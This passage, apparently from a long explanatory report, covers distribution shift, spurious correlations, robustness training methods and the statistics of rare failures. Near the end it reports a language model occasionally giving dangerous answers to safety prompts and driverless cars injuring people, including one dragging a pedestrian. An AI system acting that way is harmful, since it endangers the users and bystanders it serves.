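The clearest natural exception is Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% test accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Random variation between training runs explains only part of this range, which remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between test accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Training on randomly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

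Some of the spread may come from the test data. Many of the images are patches of the same tissue slide, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than images. Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, and accuracy under shift became much more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a smaller effect.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation can even reverse on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among the classifiers built from the same network, those with higher test accuracy were less accurate at the new hospital, and this held for nearly every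 network.

The differences in test accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of test accuracy. Across this range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with test accuracy, then fell.

An earlier large study had reported no trade-off of this kind. Teney and colleagues could reproduce that result by plotting only the classifiers trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks on one graph. The networks differed so much at the new hospital that the downward trends within them were no longer visible.

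They found inverse relations, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets. These included Waterbirds and a collection of research papers from different years, where they used only standard training methods. The version of a model with the highest test accuracy often did not do best on the shifted data. This matters because developers commonly use test accuracy, or accuracy on similar data, to decide when to stop training.

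The evidence is strongest for choices between versions of one model. Researchers designed Waterbirds to make a cue fail, and the Camelyon17 trend concerns small differences in test accuracy. Neither result is a reason for a buyer to prefer a model with 80% test accuracy to one with 95%.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to make accuracy on the original data negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data.

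### Shifts that leave the cue useful

Someone might take the straight lines as evidence that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice. The more accurate models mostly stay ahead when the data shift, but they should fall behind if their lead came from spurious cues.

The two rules from the simplified Waterbirds task show a gap in this reasoning. This is their accuracy as the background matches the bird less often:

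| Share of matching backgrounds | Follow the background | Follow the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 90% |
| 92% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% |

If the share falls to 92%, the cue is weaker but the background rule is still more accurate. A researcher who tested both rules on this shift would see the more accurate rule keep its lead, and might wrongly conclude that neither depends on a spurious cue. The order reverses only if the share falls below 90%.

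A shift therefore has to change the cue enough to expose a model's reliance on it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) states, as a general condition, that the link between the cue and the answer must reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough compared with the noise. It also shows that in benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy on the original data does not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted data.

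Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) developed this into necessary and sufficient conditions in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They then audited the leading datasets, including some from WILDS and from DomainBed, a test collection presented in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Most still showed accuracy on the line. The researchers call such datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, because a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on them. According to Stanford HAI, they also found harmful spurious correlations in a dataset of online comments, so the problem affects text as well as images.

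The straight lines are therefore not evidence that models are safe from failing cues, since a benchmark cannot show this if its cues never fail. How often cues fail in deployment is a separate question. Most natural shifts may leave them useful, in which case the benchmarks are representative and test accuracy is usually a good guide. Or the people who built the benchmarks may have happened not to include the harmful shifts. An audit of benchmarks cannot determine which explanation is right, because it contains no sample of actual deployments.

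Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize datasets without accuracy on the line and look for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic. That makes sense for testing whether a model resists spurious cues. But such a collection would exaggerate how often test accuracy is misleading, because it would leave out the cases where test accuracy is a good guide.

### Searching for images where better models do worse

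An average over a shifted test set can also hide a group of cases on which the models that were more accurate before the shift do worse. Suppose three models classify 100 photographs from a new location, 60 taken by day and 40 by night.

| Model | Test accuracy | Right by day (of 60) | Right by night (of 40) | Right overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| B | 85% | 42 | 20 | 62 |
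| C | 90% | 48 | 16 | 64 |

Overall, the more accurate models stay ahead. At night, they are the worst.

In this example the time of day identifies the group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method, OODSelect, that looks for such groups without any labels of this kind. It works as follows:

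1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training distribution and measure the test accuracy of each.
2. Run every model on every shifted example and record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose a target size S and give each example a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the example is in the subset and 0 that it is not.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the weights so as to minimise

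correlation(test accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

The first term pushes the search towards examples on which models with higher test accuracy do worse. The second keeps the subset near the target size, and λ sets how strictly. The correlation is calculated from probit-scaled accuracies and ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers search with one group of models and report the correlation for a separate group.

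They applied the method to seven shifts and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

| Task | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormal finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
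| Tumour images, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera trap (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. At the camera trap, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, which included more partly hidden animals and infrared photographs than the rest. The search found little in PACS. It could reverse the correlation on only about one sketch in sixteen, even though recognising sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons is a drastic change.

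In the chest X-ray result, models with higher test accuracy tended to do worse on average across the 55,000 selected images, but not necessarily on each one. Test accuracy may make almost no difference on many of them. The correlation also measures how consistent the trend is, not how steep. Overall accuracy combines these images with the other 16,433. Leaving the probit scale aside, it can rise with test accuracy only if the gain on the smaller group is more than 55,000/16,433 ≈ 3.3 times the loss on the larger one. A hospital that sees the full mix of patients should still choose the model with the higher test accuracy. The subset matters for the selected patients and for a clinic whose patients resemble them.

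### Could any search have found such subsets?

A search designed to produce a negative correlation might be expected to find one among tens of thousands of images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues included several controls. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that the most models got wrong had correlations near zero, so the method isn't simply collecting difficult cases. Picking the images least like the training images, according to a pretrained network, didn't find the negative correlations either.

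The most important control is the use of held-out models. The reversal persisted in these models, though it should have disappeared if the search had merely exploited accidents in the answers of particular models. It also persisted, more weakly, when the two groups of models came from different design families.

Testing held-out models guards against a lucky choice of models, but the result could still depend on a lucky choice of images, because the new models classify the same ones. The researchers selected those images because, among similar models, the ones with higher test accuracy did worse on that set. To show that the set represents a kind of case that will recur, they would need to describe it, collect new images that fit the description and find the reversal again. Their descriptions so far are limited. Among the chest X-rays, one category of abnormality around the lungs appeared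 in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The difference is statistically significant but too small for a hospital to use in identifying which patients are at risk. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the selected photographs in the other datasets, but got inconsistent answers, such as "frost" and "motion blur".

Held-out models are also scored against the same labels, so testing them does not rule out labelling errors. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a model that reads it correctly counts as wrong, and better models can appear to do worse. The same could happen if the new hospital defines an abnormal finding differently, which would be concept shift. One of the study's own results counts against labelling as the main explanation. Among vision-language models with no task-specific training on these datasets, higher test accuracy went with higher accuracy on the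 selected images, with correlations of 0.94 for the X-rays and at least 0.62 elsewhere. Faulty labels should have penalised the better vision-language models too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what models learn from the particular training data, which is consistent with a spurious cue. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, since these models may have seen all of the images during pretraining.

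The theory behind the line already allows for this result. Miller and colleagues expect a line only when the shift is unrelated to the models, and OODSelect chooses the shift using knowledge of how the models behave. The OODSelect results show that ordinary shifted data already contain the cases needed to break the line, sometimes in large numbers. Whether those cases will be concentrated in a deployment depends on its users or patients, not on test accuracy.

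### Language models

Large language models complicate the comparison because developers pretrain them on huge collections of text, so it is often unclear what counts as in-distribution. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, avoided the problem by comparing a model's loss on one collection of text with its loss on another, or on test questions. For a test question, the loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Using more than 6,000 saved versions of models from different stages of training, they found that the two losses follow a curve:

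loss on B ≈ K × (loss on A − Eₐ)^κ + E_b.

Here Eₐ and E_b are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection can reach on A and B, and the researchers fit K and κ to the data. The curve moved a lot when they changed the pretraining data, but barely moved when they changed the model's size or switched to a very different design.

As with images, models trained on the same data that have similar losses on one set of text will also have similar losses on another. But the result is less useful to a buyer, because competing developers train on different data, so their models can lie on different curves. A model's loss can also be predictable when the model is not useful. One design never did better than guessing on a set of science questions, though its loss on them followed the curve as closely as elsewhere. The two standard models the researchers trained for these comparisons had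 only about 420 million parameters each, far fewer than current commercial systems.

Rewording the questions is a milder shift. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy on benchmark questions with how often a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of them. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones. The result for larger models supports the view that more accurate models stay ahead, but only indirectly, because a model can be consistently wrong. Each data point is one model on one dataset, so differences between datasets may explain part of both correlations.

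Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, measured accuracy under several shifts. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on the same dataset and seven others. The largest model in each family gave these results after training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

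| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |

The model with the higher accuracy on SNLI was far ahead on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, and far behind on SciTail, which comes from science questions. A two-point lead on the ordinary test did not predict which model would do better on a given shift. Larger leads were more predictive, and the biggest model in each family usually did best.

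Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted dataset will do so on others. At many points during fine-tuning, they predicted accuracy on each shifted dataset from accuracy on the ordinary one. They recorded the difference between actual and predicted accuracy, which is close to effective robustness, and correlated these differences between pairs of datasets. Some pairs were strongly positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and there was no clear trend with model size or training set. In these experiments, which covered one kind of task and very small training sets, robustness to one shift was not evidence of robustness to another. A developer who wants to show that a model handles shifts better than its test accuracy implies therefore has to test it on several shifted datasets.

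## Training methods meant to remove spurious cues

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any cue that lowers its average error, so researchers have proposed dozens of methods to discourage reliance on cues that may fail. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), invariant risk minimisation and last-layer retraining are among the best known. All of them need information beyond the inputs and labels that ordinary training uses.

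### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss on the group that the model handles worst:

worst-group loss = maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g).

In the simplified Waterbirds task, ordinary training favours the background rule, which makes fewer errors overall. Group DRO favours the bird rule, because the background rule fails on every mismatched image. Like worst-group accuracy, the worst-group loss bounds performance on any new mix of the same groups, but not on a group absent from training.

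Someone has to label the group of every training example, so the developer must already know which cue to worry about. The finished model doesn't need these labels.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO, like giving rare groups more weight, can fail in large networks, because a network that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss left to correct. One remedy was to stop training early, before the network could memorise the rare examples. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

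| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The early-stopped models' average accuracy was one to four points lower than that of models trained the ordinary way. Early stopping didn't help ordinary training, and neither did the strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7% when ordinary training was stopped early.

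A Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights still lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test images on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. The researchers therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by the developer. The smallest group has 56 images and the largest has 3,498, so the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group.

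### Requiring the same predictor in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs training data from several environments, such as hospitals, and a record of which environment each example came from. The model has two parts: Φ turns an input into features, and a classifier w predicts the answer from them. Training looks for the Φ and w that

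minimise the total error over all environments, provided that w is the best classifier for the features Φ(x) in each environment separately.

In the earlier numerical example, the cause X₁ satisfies this condition because its best multiplier w is the same in every environment. The best multiplier for the effect X₂ varies between environments, which rules out X₂ as the only feature.

Later papers showed that invariant risk minimization can fail to find the intended predictor. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that, for a linear model, the method's best solution is the intended one only if there are more training environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise, a model can satisfy the method's condition and get a lower error by relying on the varying features. Data from five hospitals, for example, could easily have more than five such features. *Does Invariant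 Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that a simplified form of the method failed on a problem with two binary inputs, even though two environments contained enough information to identify the right predictor.

Researchers usually demonstrate the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label. The strength of the link between colour and label differs between environments, and in one of them the link reverses. The method can raise accuracy in that environment by more than ten points, but the gain depends on how researchers choose the final model.

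### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of an image network is usually a linear classifier that weights the features from earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated whether networks fail to learn the useful features or learn them but give them too little weight.

Networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% when tested on birds against plain grey, compared with 73.8% on the usual backgrounds. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey test images. Even when every training image had a matching background, worst-group accuracy was 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the usual backgrounds. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often overrode that information.

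This suggests a cheap repair:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group.
3. Refit the last layer on this set and leave the other layers unchanged.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that this method matched or outperformed the leading ones on standard tests of spurious correlation. The method needs group labels only for the small set.

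Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers have discarded the useful features. The researchers tested this by joining digits to photographs of cars and trucks, as Shah and colleagues had done. They could recover the vehicle almost fully when the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of training images, but not when it always did. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, refitted a classifier on features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

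### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for coping with new environments, but had tested them on different data with different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. They tested nine algorithms, including ordinary training, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, on seven image datasets. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

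Settings include the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. To choose among the 20 resulting models, a researcher needs validation data, which are examples set aside for this purpose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three sources:

| Source of validation data | Ordinary training, average | Best other method, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
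|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, whichever source the researchers used. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results they listed on four of the datasets. They suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning explain why.

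The Colored MNIST columns show how much the validation data matter. Suppose a developer is choosing between the background rule and the bird rule from the simplified Waterbirds task. The background rule scores higher on validation images from the training distribution, so the developer picks it. If most validation images have mismatched backgrounds, the developer picks the bird rule. A training method can therefore produce a good model that the developer rejects because of the validation data used.

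Choosing settings with data from the test environment avoids this, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, because that environment is supposed to be unknown. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. The methods that did well on Waterbirds had similar help. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that they all used validation sets with many examples from the minority groups.

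### Two explanations for the tie

The tie could mean that the methods don't work, or that the benchmarks don't contain the shifts the methods are meant for. The second explanation is the misspecification argument of Salaudeen and colleagues.

DomainBed partly supports the second explanation. In six of its seven datasets, a new environment changes how the images look but probably has little effect on their correct labels. Only Colored MNIST has a cue that is certain to fail. With test-environment validation, invariant risk minimisation gained 11.7 points on Colored MNIST, but losses on the other datasets, including 5.6 points on the largest, offset most of that gain. DomainBed also used environments as the groups for group DRO, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had used combinations of cue and label. The tie is therefore weak evidence against group DRO in its original use.

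Separating these explanations requires data in which a known cue fails and settings chosen without using the test environment. If the special methods outperformed the baseline on that data but only matched it elsewhere, the problem would lie with the other benchmarks. If they only matched it there too, the problem would lie with the methods or the way researchers choose between models. Colored MNIST with validation data from the training environments meets both conditions, and the special method only matched the baseline. The same method outperformed the baseline with better validation data, so it could evidently produce a better model, but ordinary validation couldn't identify it.

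### A larger test with built-in cues

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, ran a much larger test, comparing 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test distributions and training over 100,000 models. Some pairs were designed so that a cue such as colour matched the label in 99% of training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. In others, some kinds of image were rare or absent in training. Many pairs combined several of these shifts.

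Spurious correlations were the hardest shift. Adding another shift to one hardly lowered accuracy further. The special methods still had no clear advantage over ordinary training, while a simple technique that randomly alters the training images, called RandAugment, often helped. These are average accuracies over all the shifts, for networks trained from scratch and networks pretrained on ImageNet:

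| Method | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real-world data, from scratch | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |

This makes it less likely that the benchmarks alone explain the tie. But on the controlled data, the validation and training images had the same distribution, so a model that used the cue would again have looked better than it was. The averages also include shifts without any spurious correlation, which may hide a gain on the shifts that have one.

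### When the rare groups are tiny

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) gave the methods true group labels but very little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight from each minority group, and 200 validation images, with only two from each. They first trained a biased network from scratch, then tried to correct it.

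Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. The most successful was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters an image just enough to change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the network was probably relying on a spurious cue, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label. These are worst-group accuracies on five of the nine dataset versions:

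| Task and cue | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumours; hospital's image colours | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

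Counterfactual distillation had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine versions. However, its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. This gave the method knowledge that the others lacked, so its lead isn't purely a result of better training.

Delzer and Bender's test was unusually hard for last-layer retraining. They had no other images available, so they refitted the layer on images from the original training set. In most cases they used 32 images that the network had already memorised, which left almost no error to learn from. The method worked well on the follicle data, which provided 93 images per group, because the network still got many of them wrong. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since it started from a network that was already biased.

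Two validation images per group are too few to choose a model reliably. A model that guesses on a minority group gets both images right a quarter of the time. If 20 such models guess independently, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99%. Delzer and Bender found that large searches over settings often selected models that did much worse on the test set than on the validation set.

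Real projects usually lack group labels as well. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the parts that influenced the network's decision. It worked well for background brightness but gave no usable labels for gender in the hair-colour task. In one version of the smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there.

### Has large-scale pretraining solved the problem?

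Pretraining has reduced the problem but not removed it. In the comparison by Jeon and colleagues, pretraining raised the average accuracy of every method they trained, and ordinary training gained 19 points on the controlled data. Using a pretrained network made far more difference there than using group DRO or invariant risk minimisation.

Part of such a gain may come from test images that resemble the pretraining data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and fitted only its last layer to the training environments of Office-Home, one of the DomainBed datasets. The network scored 67.9% on new environments, and 65.5% when they trained all of it. On sketches, which look little like ImageNet photographs, it scored 45.9% with only the last layer fitted and 77.1% when fully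 trained. DomainBed's networks for natural images were also pretrained on ImageNet, so its scores partly measure the effect of pretraining.

A developer can also use a large pretrained model without training it on the task, so that it cannot pick up a spurious cue from the task's training set. Jeon and colleagues found that such models beat most of the trained methods, even pretrained ones, when the training data contained a spurious correlation. They averaged 82.3% on the controlled data but 32.2% on the real-world data. GPT-4o, for example, was right on about 58% of the tumour images, where guessing gives 50%. Changing only the wording of the instructions could shift a model's accuracy by 37 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

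In newer work, networks trained on biased data still rely on spurious cues. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested whether a pretrained language model could make an image network rely less on them. With ordinary training, the network recognised 12.5% of waterbirds shown on land. Passing its features through a frozen part of a language model raised this to 20.2%, and training the network to match the language model's similarities between classes raised it to 18.2%. Both versions remained far more accurate on waterbirds shown on water, at 86.8% and 83.5%.

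## Why rare events escape accuracy and ordinary test sets

Delzer and Bender had two validation images per minority group, so they could hardly tell a good model from one that scored well by chance. Many events that matter most in deployment are far rarer than those groups. People use "rare" for several different things, and accuracy fails to reveal each for a different reason.

| What is rare | Example | Why accuracy does not reveal it |
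|---|---|---|
| A class | A tumour, among X-rays of mostly healthy patients | The test set includes such cases, but they hardly affect the average |
| A failure on an ordinary input | A chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a prompt that it almost always handles safely | The test set includes the input, but the model probably handles it well when tested |
| A circumstance | A motorway ramp closed for construction | The test set probably includes no such case |

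### Rare classes and base rates

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a tumour. A program that always answers "no tumour" is 99.9% accurate and never finds one. To see what is wrong with it, a developer has to measure patients with and without the disease separately:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags.
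- Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

Precision depends on the other two and on prevalence, which is how common the disease is:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and use it on 100,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 0.1% |
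|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10,000 | 100 |
| Patients correctly flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Patients wrongly flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 90% | 99.9% |

The model is equally good at recognising the disease in both populations. Where the disease is rare, its accuracy is higher, yet eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Its accuracy there is also 0.9 percentage points lower than that of the program that never flags anyone. A precision of 8% may be acceptable if flagged patients get a second scan, but not if they go straight to surgery.

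The change from one column to the other is label shift, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, and a clinic can calculate precision from them and its own prevalence. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 patients would include only about ten with the rarer disease, and an estimate of 90% from ten patients has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Developers often add positive cases to the test set for this reason. With 1,000 positive cases the standard error falls to 0.95 points, but accuracy and precision measured on the enlarged set apply to a population with far more disease than the clinic will see.

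### Tumours that models missed

In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, a network classified 750 test X-rays as showing no tumour, a benign tumour or a malignant one, with 85.2% accuracy. Most of its errors were missed tumours, with 61 benign and 16 malignant cases labelled "No Tumour". Just over half of the test images showed a tumour. For detecting any tumour, benign or malignant, accuracy was 86.9%, sensitivity 79.9% and the false-positive rate 5.7%.

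If those two rates held at a clinic where 1% of X-rays show a tumour, accuracy would rise to about 94%. The network would still miss one tumour in five, and its precision would fall from about 94% to 12%.

*AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026, BMC Oral Health) describes a network that sorted X-rays of the jaw into abscesses, cysts and tumours. It was 96.4% accurate on its training images and 71.1% accurate on 90 test cases. In the test set, it recognised 87.5% of the abscesses, 72.5% of the cysts and none of the tumours. These percentages imply that the test set had 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and only 10 tumours, so a network that missed every tumour could still have scored 88.9%. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight by averaging the sensitivities for the three classes, was 53.3%.

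Yesil attributes the poor results on tumours to the data rather than the network's design, because a second network of a different kind also did badly on them. The results only partly support this. The second network located 60% of the tumours and identified 30% as tumours, but it identified only 32.5% of the cysts, which were four times as common in the test set. There were only ten tumours, so each one changes the score by ten percentage points.

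Dental AI often has low sensitivity for particular conditions. In the pilot study *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging*, software was 82% accurate on panoramic X-rays. It detected 94% of missing teeth but only 25% of the findings in a catch-all category, "Other Pathology". The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Odontogenous Cysts and Ameloblastomas* concludes that AI recognises healthy patients well but is not yet sensitive enough to disease.

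### Rare failures and the rule of three

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt safely many times and then answer it dangerously. Safety benchmarks typically collect only one to three answers per prompt, as Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. If a model answers a prompt dangerously 1% of the time, three answers have about a 3% chance of including a dangerous one. Worst-group accuracy doesn't help, because the failures may not belong to any identifiable group of inputs.

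Broadwater took about 90 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and ran two tests on several models. The first imitated normal practice, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. The second collected many more answers per prompt, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the first test could have substantially different failure rates on the second. Some of this may come from the higher temperatures rather than the extra answers. Gibberish also counted as a failure, so the failure rates don't measure harm alone.

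Often a developer runs a long test and sees no failures at all. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and n independent uses all go well. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

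| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still fail thousands of times in a million uses. The tests give only an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect system would always pass them all, and one that fails on average twice in a thousand uses would do so 13.5% of the time.

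If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 4.7 million trials instead of three million. The 3/n approximation is poor when n is very small. The jaw network recognised none of ten tumours, so 3/n gives an upper bound of 30% on its sensitivity, while the exact equation gives 26%.

### Expecting one failure and seeing none

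If a system fails once in a million uses on average, a million uses will produce one failure on average. It doesn't follow that a failure is certain. The chance of none is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%,

so the chance of at least one is 63%. There is a 37% chance of exactly one failure and a 26% chance of two or more, which is how the average comes to one. A developer who tests this system a million times therefore has better than a one-in-three chance of a clean record. After three million trials, the expected number of failures is three and the chance of seeing at least one is 95%, which is the rule of three again.

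These calculations require independent trials, and repeated answers to one prompt may not be independent. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. A developer who tests 100 random prompts ten times each has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, because repeating a prompt adds no information. With 1,000 different prompts, that chance is about one in 23,000. But if the model fails at random on 1% of its answers to every prompt, the two tests are equally likely to reveal a failure. Broadwater treats independence as an approximation and warns that correlated answers would make the stated uncertainty too small.

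Few developers can run millions of realistic trials and check every result, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer trials but rely on additional assumptions.

### Circumstances missing from the test

A developer can repeat a prompt as often as the budget allows, but can't deliberately test a situation that nobody has thought of. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual road scene and each occurs once per million miles. A car would meet one of these scenes every 1,000 miles on average. But in a test of 100,000 miles, each kind would have only a 9.5% chance of appearing, so about 905 of the 1,000 kinds would be missing. The test would give no direct evidence about those, and reweighting its results couldn't supply any.

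Driverless taxis have encountered many such scenes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a car run by Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project. In October 2025, a routing error sent the car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not qualified to drive on freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely, but the next one hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Daniel Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (June 2026) reports a recall of Waymo's cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

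Experience with one rare event may not help with the next, because the right response can differ. In 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped with her underneath. It should have stayed still, but it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes when it should have moved.

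### How far a driverless car would have to drive

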